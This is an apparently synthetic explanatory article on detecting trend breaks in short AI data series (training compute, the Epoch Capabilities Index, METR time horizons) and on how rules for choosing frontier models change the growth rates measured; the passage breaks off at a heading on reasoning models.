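# Detecting Trend Breaks in Short AI Data Series, and How the Choice of Frontier Models Affects Them

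## AI trend series and what counts as a break in one

A trend break occurs when a quantity starts to grow faster or slower, or moves suddenly to a new level. Forecasts of AI usually extend a past trend, so they depend heavily on whether that trend has recently changed. One common claim is that AI progress sped up after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. This combines two claims, one about training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model) and one about capability (what the finished model can do). Either could be true without the other, and both rest on less data than there appears to be in the charts.

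### Growth on a log scale

A quantity that quadruples every year might run 1, 4, 16, 64, 256. On a linear axis, the last step is much larger than any earlier one, so the curve seems to take off near the right-hand edge wherever the chart stops, even though the growth rate is constant. A log axis gives equal distances to equal factors, so steady growth appears as a straight line and the slope changes only when the growth rate does.

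The slope of that line is the logarithm of the growth rate. For 4x per year, log₁₀ 4 = 0.602, so the quantity gains 0.60 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. One doubling is log₁₀ 2 = 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time is 0.301 / 0.602 = 0.5 years, or 6 months. For 5x per year, the slope is 0.699 and the doubling time is 0.301 / 0.699 = 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months. A doubling time of D days corresponds to growth of 2^(365/D)x per year. Some analysts use natural logarithms, which give 4x per year a slope of 1.39, so slopes from two analyses are comparable only if both use the same base.

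### Three series and their data points

The research group Epoch AI maintains the main record of training compute. Each data point is a model with a publication date and an estimate of the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) used to train it. When the developer does not publish this number, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses an estimate based on the model's design and training data, or on the hardware and training time. For Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B, the calculation is 6 operations × 72 billion parameters × 7 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. If training compute grows 4x per year, a factor of 3 equals nine or ten months of growth, and a factor of 30 equals nearly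 two and a half years.

In May 2024 Epoch AI fitted a trend to 333 estimates of training compute for notable models, which it lists for their citations, record results, historical importance or wide use. Compute had grown 4.1x per year since 2010, and Epoch recommended summarizing recent growth as 4x to 5x per year.

The second series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. Each data point is a model's release date and score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports a score of 157 for that model, which was released in April 2026 and ranked third among the 176 models tracked at the time. Analysts fit trends to ECI scores without taking logs.

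A point on that scale may not always mean the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a proper interval scale, on which every unit stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for heat. If Lewis is right, a bend in the ECI could come from uneven units rather than a change in the rate of improvement. The objection is much weaker for training compute, which is a count, even if it is badly estimated. For capability, it is a good reason to check for the same break in a second measure built differently.

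METR, an organisation that tests AI models, supplies one. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks of between a second and many hours, mostly in software, and ran each model about eight times on every task. For each model they then fitted an S-shaped curve:

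p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, β the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function. When t = h, the argument of σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. Each data point consists of a model, its release date and h. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not measure how long the model can work unattended.

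Kwa and colleagues regressed log h on release date for 13 models and found that h doubled every 212 days, or grew about 3.3x per year. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon because an error that changes every horizon by a similar factor shifts all the points on a log scale by roughly the same distance, without changing the slope. This would happen if the tasks were unusually easy for AI, which would make every horizon too long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, also found the slope more reliable. A systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

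Errors that differ between early and late models can change the slope of a trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% faster progress, which is roughly the fall in the doubling time, but the slope steepened by 26%, and the growth rate rose from about 4.6x to 6.9x per year. Combining old estimates for the early models with new ones for the late models could therefore create a false bend in the trend.

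The measure is also less reliable for the newest models. METR warns on its page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the enlarged set, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Line, kink, jump and curve

Let y be the log of training compute, the log of the time horizon, or the ECI score. Let t be time in years, T the date of the supposed break, and S a variable that is 0 before T and 1 afterwards.

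| Shape | Equation | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | No break: growth went on at its old rate |
| Kink | y = a + bt + c(t − T)S | The growth rate changed at T, for instance because developers began to raise their budgets faster |
| Jump | y = a + bt + dS | A one-off gain, after which the old rate resumed |
| Jump with a new slope | y = a + bt + dS + c(t − T)S | A one-off gain and a new rate, as from a technique that helps at once and then improves quickly |
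| Smooth curve | y = a + bt + ct², among others | The growth rate was changing all along, and no date is special |

In the kink model, the extra term is zero at T, so the two lines meet there, and c is the change in slope. Suppose compute growth rose from 4x to 5x per year at the launch of ChatGPT. Then c is log₁₀ 5 − log₁₀ 4 = 0.699 − 0.602 = 0.097. Compute would be 1.56 times what the old line predicts after two years, and would take almost five years to reach 3 times, the error that Epoch allows in a single "Confident" record. Averaging over many models shrinks that error, but a recent, moderate kink is still hard to see. A larger kink can be seen sooner, such as the one in Epoch's preferred fit to the ECI, where growth rises from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024.

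A jump shifts the level of a series without changing its growth rate. If the series grows 4x per year, a one-off doubling puts it permanently six months ahead of its old trend. A forecast that treats the jump as a kink will have an error that grows every year.

A jump with a new slope has predicted capability well in recent work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight fits on four metrics. On three of the metrics, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. This fit splits the data by type of model instead of at a date, and the first reasoning models arrived in 2024, well after ChatGPT.

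Smooth curves can take several forms. The slope of the quadratic in the table, b + 2ct, changes a little every day. A hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), climbs without limit as t approaches t₀. Two straight segments can follow a gentle curve closely, so when a kinked line fits better than a straight one, that is evidence that the path is not straight, but only weak evidence that something happened at T.

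"Exponential" has two meanings in these analyses. In Epoch's compute analysis, a "simple exponential" is the straight line in the table, because y is already a log. In Epoch's 2026 comparison, the "exponential" is a curve, y = a + be^(ct). When y is the log of the time horizon, this means the horizon itself grows double-exponentially. METR uses the first meaning when it reports that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. It rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowing yet, and without any slowing, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

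### How short the series are

Epoch AI's December 2025 ECI analysis covered 149 models, of which 17 beat every earlier model. Only four of those 17 (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) came out before ChatGPT, all within the fourteen weeks between 8 December 2021 and 15 March 2022. Any slope "before ChatGPT" would be based on those fourteen weeks. The uncertainty ranges of the four scores also overlap, with Gopher's running from 82 to 110 and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122. The ECI series in Epoch's 2026 comparison starts with GPT-3.5, so it includes only one model from before ChatGPT's launch.

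METR's original set of tasks yielded time horizons for 33 models, 17 of them the best at their release. The enlarged set has so far yielded horizons for 14 models, 11 of them the best at their release, in METR's January update. Only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 date from before 2023, and GPT-3.5's date needs care. The original GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested a later stand-in and gave it GPT-3.5's release date. Epoch's copy of the data uses the stand-in's own date, September 2023, which moves the measurement from before the launch of ChatGPT to after it.

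Training compute is the only one of the three with a long record before November 2022, though Epoch's 2024 analysis had only eighteen months of data after that date. Series limited to one developer can be very short. Anthropic fitted one trend line to eight of its own models. Epoch's series of OpenAI's flagship GPT models had only five, and its estimated growth rate was 10.9x per year, with an uncertainty range of 4x to 63x.

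### Residuals, standard errors, intervals and p-values

A residual is the distance between a data point and the fitted line. On a log scale, this distance corresponds to the ratio of the observed value to the predicted one. A line growing 4x per year from GPT-3 predicts 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of December 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch's estimate is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the residual is a factor of 1.25, or 0.10 orders of magnitude.

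The standard error of a slope is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if chance had dealt a different set of points. For a straight line with independent errors it is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical size of a residual and t̄ the average date. The sum grows with the number of points and, more steeply, with the time they span. Suppose models scatter around the line by about a factor of two. Seventeen of them, spaced evenly over four years, give a standard error of 0.06 orders of magnitude per year. Eight over two years give 0.16. Looking for a break means cutting a series into pieces, and each piece is both smaller and shorter.

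A confidence interval turns this into a range. The procedure for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. In the example, if the true rate is 4x per year and the estimate matches it, the interval is 3.0x to 5.4x with the seventeen models and 1.6x to 10x with the eight. Real intervals can be just as wide. Epoch estimated growth in training compute since February 2022 at 4.4x per year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That range includes both a marked slowdown from the long-run 4.1x per year and a speed-up to 10x, which would make the slope about 1.6 times as steep.

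Intervals also differ in which sources of uncertainty they include. Epoch computes its intervals by refitting the trend to resampled sets of models. METR resamples tasks and attempts, so its interval of 171 to 249 days for the original doubling time includes uncertainty from the sample of tasks and attempts, but not from which models developers happened to release.

The p-value for a kink is the probability of seeing a change in slope at least as large as the one observed if the trend were actually straight. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 3% chance that there was no break. A large p-value does not show that the trend was straight, because tests on short series often miss real changes. In 2026, Epoch found no acceleration in its fourth metric, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, but noted that the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which left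 little power to detect an acceleration.

### The order of work

An analyst first chooses the AI models by a rule written down before looking at the trend, because a choice made afterwards can create or hide a break. The analyst then tests a straight line against one with a break at a date fixed in advance, here 30 November 2022, and compares the result with other dates and other shapes. Some date will always fit best, so a best-fitting date is little evidence of a break on its own. For notable language models, Epoch's best-fitting jump falls in November 2022, but the line with no break still scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Finally, the analyst repeats the whole analysis with other reasonable choices of AI models, start dates and measures, and reports every result, including those in which the break disappears.

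## Deciding which models are the frontier

Epoch AI's database holds more than 3,000 models, most of which were never among the most advanced of their day. To measure how fast the frontier moved, analysts must first decide which models belonged to it, and they use at least seven rules to do so. Two of these rules, applied to the same data, give growth rates that differ by more than the gap between 4x and 5x per year, which is about the size of break an analyst might hope to find.

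### Seven rules

To build a record series, the analyst goes through the models in order of release and keeps each one that beats every earlier model on a chosen measure, such as training compute or a capability score.

A running top N is more lenient. The analyst ranks each new model against all models released so far and keeps it if it is in the top N. It then stays in the series even if larger models later push it down the ranking. With N = 1, this is the record series. Epoch uses N = 10 for training compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used the same rule in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, cutting their 276 models to 41.

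A near-record rule keeps a model if its compute is at least a set fraction of the largest so far. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, set the fraction at 10%, so a model could use a tenth of the previous record holder's compute and still count. Epoch AI later described this rule as keeping models "within 10%" of the record, which would exclude almost everything except new records. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examined a similar rule as a possible basis for regulation. That rule covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run.

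A residual threshold compares each model with its contemporaries. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, calculated

z = (log C − m) / s

where C is the model's compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among models published at around the same time. From late 2015 on, they called a model "large-scale" if z was at least 0.76. That number has no theoretical basis. They first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their picks. They also gave two versions of the window, 1.5 years on either side of the model in one place and 2 years in another. Cottier and colleagues tried a variant that fits one line to all models and keeps the 20% that lie furthest above it.

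A flagship rule keeps only the models in a named line, such as OpenAI's GPT series. A single-company rule applies one of the other rules to one developer's releases. Epoch's 2024 study, for example, kept the models that had ranked among their developer's ten largest. The analyst must still decide what counts as one company. Epoch counted Google Brain, DeepMind and Google Research as one developer throughout, although Brain and DeepMind did not merge until 2023.

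Quantile regression does not discard any models. It fits a line, or a curve, that a chosen share of all the models should fall below. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used it to find the 98th percentile of benchmark scores at each level of training compute, from thousands of open models. Ordinary regression minimises the squared residuals, whereas quantile regression minimises the "pinball loss":

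ρ(r) = max(τr, (τ − 1)r)

Here r is the residual and τ is the chosen quantile. With τ = 0.98, a model one unit above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss, while a model one unit below adds only 0.02. The fitted curve therefore has about 2% of the models above it. Zhang and colleagues put compute on the horizontal axis, but the same method gives a frontier trend over time if release date is used instead.

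### One list, four rules

The twelve models below are invented and come out six months apart. The last four columns show which models each rule keeps. N is 3 because the list is short. The residual column uses Sevilla and colleagues' threshold of 0.76 with a window of 1.5 years on either side of each model. The mean and sample standard deviation include the model itself.

| Model | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Record | Top 3 | Near-record (10%) | Residual |
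|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1 × 10²¹ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | – | yes | – | – |
| C | 1.0 | 5 × 10²⁰ | – | yes | yes | – |
| D | 1.5 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | – | yes | – | – |
| E | 2.0 | 3 × 10²² | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F | 2.5 | 5 × 10²¹ | – | yes | yes | – |
| G | 3.0 | 1 × 10²² | – | yes | yes | – |
| H | 3.5 | 1 × 10²¹ | – | – | – | – |
| I | 4.0 | 5 × 10²² | yes | yes | yes | – |
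| J | 4.5 | 1 × 10²³ | yes | yes | yes | – |
| K | 5.0 | 2 × 10²² | – | – | yes | – |
| L | 5.5 | 5 × 10²³ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A straight line through the log compute of each selection gives these growth rates:

| Rule | Models kept | Slope (orders of magnitude per year) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 12 | 0.58 | 3.8x per year |
| Record series | 5 | 0.43 | 2.7x per year |
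| Running top 3 | 10 | 0.68 | 4.8x per year |
| Near-record | 9 | 0.44 | 2.8x per year |
| Residual threshold | 3 | 0.47 | 3.0x per year |

Over five years, growth at the top-3 rate would multiply compute by about 2,500, and growth at the record rate by about 150.

Most of this gap comes from B and D. Both are tiny, but they made the top 3 because few models existed when they came out. Without them, the top-3 growth rate falls from 4.8x to 3.2x. The rule also becomes stricter as more models come out. D qualified with a twentieth of the compute of the largest model at the time, but K did not qualify with a fifth.

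The residual threshold keeps only three models, and which ones it keeps depends on the window length and the date of the analysis. With a window of 2 years instead of 1.5, A drops out, leaving only E and L and a growth rate of 2.2x. When J came out, its z was 0.93, so it counted as a frontier model, and it still counted six months later, after K came out. Then L raised the average of J's window, J's z fell to 0.60, and J stopped counting as a frontier model a year after its release. An analyst who fitted the trend before L came out would have included J.

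If Lohn's rule were read as "within 10%" of the record, it would keep only A, E, I, J and L, the same five models as the record series.

### What the rule changed in real data

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI replaced the residual threshold with the running top 10 and reported results under both. For models released between 2010 and May 2024, the old rule gave growth of 3.7x per year (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x), and the new rule gave 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). The intervals do not overlap even though the data and dates were the same, and neither interval includes uncertainty about the choice of rule.

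The two slopes differ by 0.16 orders of magnitude per year, compared with 0.10 between growth rates of 4x and 5x per year. An analyst who took a "before" rate from a study using one rule and an "after" rate from a study using the other could therefore find a large break even if nothing had changed.

The published growth rates differ because they rest on different data, dates and rules for selecting models, so they are not evidence that growth in compute more than doubled around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The 2022 paper estimated growth of 2.3x per year for large-scale models, and the 2024 study estimated 5.3x for frontier models. The 2.3x covers only 2016 to 2022, comes from a much smaller database and has a 95% interval of 1.6x to 3.0x. Epoch applied the old rule to the newer data and the longer period and got 3.7x. The step from 2.3x to 3.7x therefore comes from the data and the dates,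 and the step from 3.7x to 5.3x comes from the rule.

Sevilla and colleagues' results show how much a threshold can change the growth rates measured within a single dataset. From 2016 to 2022, compute doubled every 6.7 months across all their models (about 3.5x per year). When they split the models at z = 0.76, compute doubled every 5.9 months for the regular models (4.1x per year) and every 10.7 months for the large-scale ones (2.2x per year). They warned that the slower growth of the large-scale models might be noise, since there were only 19 of them and the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 7.9 to 25.6 months.

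Cottier and colleagues compared their top-10 rule with three others, using training costs instead of compute. The results were similar except with the residual rule, which gave a flatter trend. They explained that this rule's threshold is artificially flat and excludes many early models. The threshold is measured from the average or trend of all models, so it rises only as fast as they do. In Epoch's data, notable models as a whole grew 4.1x per year, while the top 10 grew 5.3x. When the top grows faster than the average, only exceptional models exceed the threshold in the early years, and many more exceed it later. The early points are then unusually high for the frontier of their time, which makes the fitted line too flat.

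### What varying N can show

Epoch also checked whether its result depended on the choice of ten by repeating the analysis for every N from 5 to 20. This table gives a selection of the results, including the lowest and highest growth rates. The last column compares a trend with a break to a straight line, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A negative number favours the break, which in this series is a slowdown around 2018.

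| N | Growth rate per year | 90% interval | BIC, break minus straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.32x | 4.85x to 5.76x | −38.2 |
| 10 | 5.27x | 4.83x to 5.67x | −39.6 |
| 11 | 5.15x | 4.75x to 5.59x | −37.9 |
| 15 | 5.32x | 4.86x to 5.79x | −48.1 |
| 17 | 5.44x | 4.95x to 5.95x | −53.2 |
| 20 | 5.43x | 5.00x to 5.89x | −48.9 |

The growth rate hardly changes with N, and a trend with a break outperformed a straight line in every resampled dataset at every N. Cottier and colleagues also found similar cost trends for N = 3, 5 and 20. In a separate study of compute since 2018, Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences between N = 5, 10 and 15.

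This is good evidence that ten was not a lucky choice, but much weaker evidence that a top-N rule was the right kind of rule. The selections are nested, since every model in the top 5 is also in the top 10 and the top 20, so all sixteen results depend on the same largest models and share any problems with them. Changing N also raises or lowers the cutoff for inclusion by a roughly similar factor at every date, which shifts the whole series on a log scale without changing its slope. Switching to a residual threshold changes the cutoff by a factor that grows or shrinks over time, which does change the slope. The published range also starts at 5, so it does not include N = 1, the record series.

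A useful robustness check therefore includes at least one rule whose threshold for inclusion rises at a different rate. Epoch ran such a check, and the growth rate depended on the rule, at 3.7x under one and 5.3x under another.

### How each rule can mislead

A bias that is the same before and after a date cannot create a break there, but all of these rules can have a bias that changes over time, which could create one.

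#### Records

A record series includes only models that beat the previous best, so a disappointing release shows up only as a gap. Anthropic used a record series in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, leaving out every model that had not advanced the company's own frontier. The slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on which of three recent models marked the break. The company's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was close to the older, slower trend, but it scored lower than Mythos Preview, so under this rule it could not affect the estimate.

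Small errors in scores can also decide which models count as records. In Epoch AI's 2026 table of ECI scores, Claude Fable 5 holds the record at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later, scores 161.6, with an interval of 158.9 to 164.7. The first counts as a frontier model and the second as an "other release", though their intervals largely overlap. A model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to set a record, and later models that may be just as good are then left out. Scores also change when Epoch re-estimates the index. In its December 2025 data, GPT-5.2 scored two points below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out three weeks earlier, but in the 2026 table GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher.

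Records cluster when releases are frequent. Among models that do not reason step by step, GPT-4 set an ECI record in March 2023, and the next record came more than eleven months later. Nine records then followed within a year. An ordinary regression gives each model the same weight, so the year with nine records counts nine times as much as the year before it.

The record also depends on how many models are trained. Zhang and colleagues point out that the largest value in a sample tends to rise with the size of the sample, even if nothing else changes. For normally distributed values, the largest of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 about 2.5. If log compute has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, going from 10 models to 100 raises the expected compute record about threefold, even though the typical model is no larger. This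 is a serious problem for a test for a trend break at November 2022, because many companies started to train language models after ChatGPT was released. More entrants could raise the record for a while even if no existing developer changed its plans.

Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting trends to records in compute because a few outliers are likely to dominate the records. When they removed two such outliers, the very large game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the number of records between 2016 and 2022 rose from seven to nine, because later models no longer had to exceed those systems' compute.

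#### Running top N

A top-N rule is less fragile, because one outlier takes up only one of the N places. Cottier and colleagues preferred it because the selection depends only on whether the database contains the largest models, not on how many small ones it contains. Its weakness is that the first N models in the list all qualify, however small they are, and the bar stays low until the list fills up. Weak early models make the early slope too steep, which exaggerates growth and can make it appear to slow later. Starting the ranking several years before the first date in the fit reduces the problem, if the database reaches back that far.

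The bar can also move when the pace of releases changes. If twenty companies release large models in a year, up from five, the tenth-largest model will usually be closer in size to the largest. The series then loses its smaller models and its average rises. This effect is similar to the one on records, though weaker, and is also upward after ChatGPT.

#### Near-records

Under a near-record rule, the gap between the bar and the largest model is fixed, so the rule does not become stricter as the field grows. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 14 and 16 models a year, as a median, would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run from 2025 to 2028. By contrast, they expected the number of models above a fixed bar of 10²⁵ FLOP to reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. A fixed bar is convenient for a regulator but a poor basis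 for a trend, because only extraordinary models clear it early on and ordinary ones clear it later, so the average size of the models above it grows too slowly. A trend line fitted to Epoch's category of "large-scale" models, which were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, has this defect.

The drawback of the near-record rule is that it depends on a single model. An outlier that uses thirty times as much compute as its rivals raises the threshold and excludes models of ordinary frontier size until other models catch up. For this reason, Epoch considered Lohn's rule more sensitive to outliers than its own.

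#### Residual thresholds and quantiles

Both methods use models far from the frontier to locate it, so they depend on how complete the records of those models are. Epoch's list of notable models misses many small ones. Kumar and Manning point out that a model several orders of magnitude below the frontier is less likely to be cited, used or expensive enough to be included. They also left 2024 out of their fit because the database runs some months behind. If the small models are the last to be added, the average for the most recent period will be too high at first, and recent models will fail a residual threshold that they would pass a year later. J in the invented list lost its frontier status for a different reason, the arrival of a larger model, but in both cases later data can change which models count as today's frontier.

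Zhang and colleagues recommend a high quantile because, unlike a maximum, it does not rise just because there are more models. Cottier and colleagues avoid quantiles because they depend partly on models outside the frontier. These views are compatible. If developers release twice as many models of the same kinds, the expected maximum rises but the 98th percentile does not change. Adding many small models to the same set of large ones lowers the percentile without changing the maximum. The safer method depends on how the field grew, and after 2022 it probably grew in both ways.

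Quantile regression also needs a lot of data. With τ = 0.98, only one model in fifty should lie above the line. In a series of twelve models, the line is practically the maximum again, and even Epoch's 333 compute estimates would leave only about seven models above it. A lower quantile, such as the 90th percentile, gives a steadier estimate but describes a broader group of models. Unlike a record series, quantile regression also offers a way to check whether the frontier has moved. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models in the next period lay above it. If far more than 2% do, the frontier has moved. On four of their six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the 2% target, but on difficult mathematics more of the newer models than expected lay above the old curve.

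#### Flagships and single companies

Everyone knows which models are in a flagship series, and it includes disappointing models as long as they carry the name. But the series is tiny, and the developer decides what goes in it. If a company saves the next version number for a much larger model, the series will have large jumps. When Epoch AI replaced OpenAI's five flagship GPT models with all of the company's top models, the estimated growth in compute fell from 10.9x per year to 5.3x, and the 90% interval narrowed to 2.5x to 10.2x. Epoch considered the second figure more representative and added that a slowing trend would fit the five flagships better than a straight line.

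A series limited to one company excludes new competitors, so it can help show whether an established developer changed course. Epoch estimated growth of 4.9x per year for Google DeepMind (3.8x to 6.1x) and 7.1x for Meta (4.8x to 10.1x, an 80% interval in its summary). These ranges are so wide that a moderate change after November 2022 is unlikely to be detectable in any single company's series.

### Four ways of preparing capability data

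Analysts of capability series must also decide how to treat the time between releases. In its April 2026 study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways.

Epoch calls its default "SOTA on release" (SOTA stands for state of the art). It includes only models that scored strictly higher than every earlier one, so this is the record series. It keeps small or cheap models that were never meant to compete for first place from pulling the trend down whenever many of them come out.

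The "named releases" version keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and drops minor variants. A numbered model stays in even if it failed to set a record, so the series is not limited to successes. Dropping minor variants prevents a developer from adding several points to the trend by releasing several versions of one model.

The "daily max" version uses the best score available on each day as that day's data point. A year with nine records then has the same weight as a year with one, and a long wait for the next record counts as a long time without progress. But because the series is flat between records, it can seem to speed up when records only become more frequent. Suppose the best score rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates for reasoning models, and a new record comes every six months. Just before each release the series is 7 points below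 the underlying trend, and on average it is 3.5 points below. If records start to come every month, the average shortfall drops to 0.6. During the changeover, the series rises nearly 3 points more than the trend, although progress is no faster.

The "daily interpolated" version draws a straight line from each record to the next, so more frequent releases no longer look like faster progress. But the interpolated values rely on information that nobody had at the time, because the value for a day in March may depend on a model released in June.

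Neither daily version adds evidence, because a thousand daily values calculated from ten records contain only the information from those ten models. An ordinary standard error treats the days as independent, so it will be far too small. To test how stable its rankings of different curves were, Epoch removed blocks of consecutive days, 10% of the data at a time, instead of single days.

Epoch's main conclusions held in all four versions. Three of these start from the same record models and differ only in how they weight time, while the fourth, which uses named releases, selects models differently. Agreement between the named releases and any one of the others is therefore the most informative part of the check.

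### Matching the rule to the question

Each rule describes a different group of models, so the choice should follow from what the analyst wants to know.

| Question | Main rule | Rule to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Did the largest training runs start to grow faster? | Running top 10 by compute | Near-record, within a factor of ten |
| Did the best available capability start to improve faster? | Record series, interpolated by day | Named releases |
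| Did the upper end of the whole field speed up? | Quantile regression, if there are hundreds of models | Running top 20 |
| Did one developer change course? | That developer's own top 10 | All of its main numbered models |
| How many models would a regulation cover? | Near-record or a fixed threshold | The other of the two |

The running top 10 is the best starting point for testing whether the compute trend broke around November 2022. It holds up well against outliers and gaps in the record of small models, and Epoch's ranking had years to fill up before that date. The near-record rule is a good second check because its threshold depends on the largest model, regardless of how many others are released. If both show a break, new entrants crowding the top 10 are a less likely explanation. If only the top 10 shows one, the analyst should check how many developers were releasing large models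 before and after the date. A residual threshold is a poor choice for this test because later releases can change which models count as frontier on both sides of the break.

The record series is the most direct measure of capability, because people can use the best model as soon as it is available to them. The named releases should be reported alongside it to show how the models that did not set a record performed.

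Whichever rule the analyst uses, they should save a dated copy of the database and publish the list of models the rule keeps. The list should show how many models fall on each side of the proposed break, because if a rule leaves only three before November 2022, that is too few to estimate a reliable slope for that period.

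## How a changing mix of models can bend a trend

The kinds of model at the frontier change over time. Language models replaced other systems among the largest training runs, and the top of capability rankings later shifted from models that answer directly to reasoning models. Such a change can bend the frontier's trend even if each kind of model improves at a constant rate. Gaps and errors in the data can also bend it if they affect earlier and later years differently.

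### The maximum of two straight lines

Suppose that compute grows steadily for two kinds of model, so that on a log scale they follow the lines y₁ = a₁ + b₁t and y₂ = a₂ + b₂t. The record at any time is the higher of the two. If the second kind starts lower, it can overtake the first only if its line is steeper. The slope of the record therefore always rises at the crossing, from b₁ to b₂, and the crossing comes at

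t* = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₂ − b₁)

which is the gap at the start divided by the difference in slopes.

In an invented example, established models use 10²² FLOP at the start of 2018, and their compute grows 4x per year. Newcomers start with a fiftieth of that compute, but theirs grows 9x per year. The initial gap is log₁₀ 50 = 1.70 orders of magnitude, and it shrinks by 0.954 − 0.602 = 0.352 orders of magnitude each year. The newcomers catch up after 4.82 years, in late October 2022.

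| Start of year | Established models (FLOP) | Newcomers (FLOP) | Growth of the record over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | – |
| 2021 | 6.4 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 4x |
| 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4x |
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.6x |
| 2024 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9x |

The record bends upward a month before the launch of ChatGPT, although no developer in the example changed its plans. The date of the bend is also sensitive to the newcomers' starting compute. If they had started at a hundredth of the established models' compute instead of a fiftieth, the crossing would have come in September 2023.

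A crossing of this kind can only bend a record series upward, so a slowdown in the record must have another cause. An average over all models can bend either way. Suppose established models and newcomers both grow 4x per year, but newcomers are a tenth the size and their share of releases rises from 10% to 50% within a year. The average falls 0.4 orders of magnitude below its old path, and growth that year appears to be only 1.6x. Many companies released small language models in 2023, which could hide a speed-up in a series that includes all models.

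The check is to fit by group. In the notation of the kink model, each group g gets its own line, and both share one change in slope at T:

y = a_g + b_g t + c(t − T)S

If c is large when the analyst pools the groups but close to zero when each group has its own line, the bend probably came from the changing mix of models. This comparison requires several models of each kind on both sides of T.

### Language models catching up

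Epoch AI found in its 2024 study that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x per year between June 2017 and May 2024 (90% interval 7.4x to 12.2x). For notable models of all kinds, it grew 4.1x per year since 2010. But for the ten largest language models, growth slowed around mid-2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) to about 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x).

Epoch's explanation is that language models were catching up with the largest AI models of any kind. They started small and grew quickly as they became popular. They reached the scale of the largest models around the launch of GPT-3 in May 2020, then grew at about the same rate as the wider frontier. This is plausible because developers in a small field can expand onto chips and clusters of a size already in use, while those at the frontier have to wait for bigger ones.

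Language models, unlike the newcomers in the invented example, did not keep their pace after the crossing. If their training compute had grown 9.5x per year from GPT-3 onward, the largest model of December 2023 would have used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 17 times Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra. The later rate is less certain than the slowdown. Epoch estimated growth of 6.7x per year after mid-2020 when it allowed a jump as well as a change of slope, and it considers rates of up to 7x consistent with the evidence.

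In a test for a trend break at November 2022, a "before" period that starts in 2017 includes three years of catching up, which makes its slope too steep. A real speed-up after ChatGPT's launch could then look like no change, or even a slowdown. Comparing a slope for all models before the launch with a slope for language models after it could cause the opposite error, showing a speed-up that didn't happen.

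### Reasoning models

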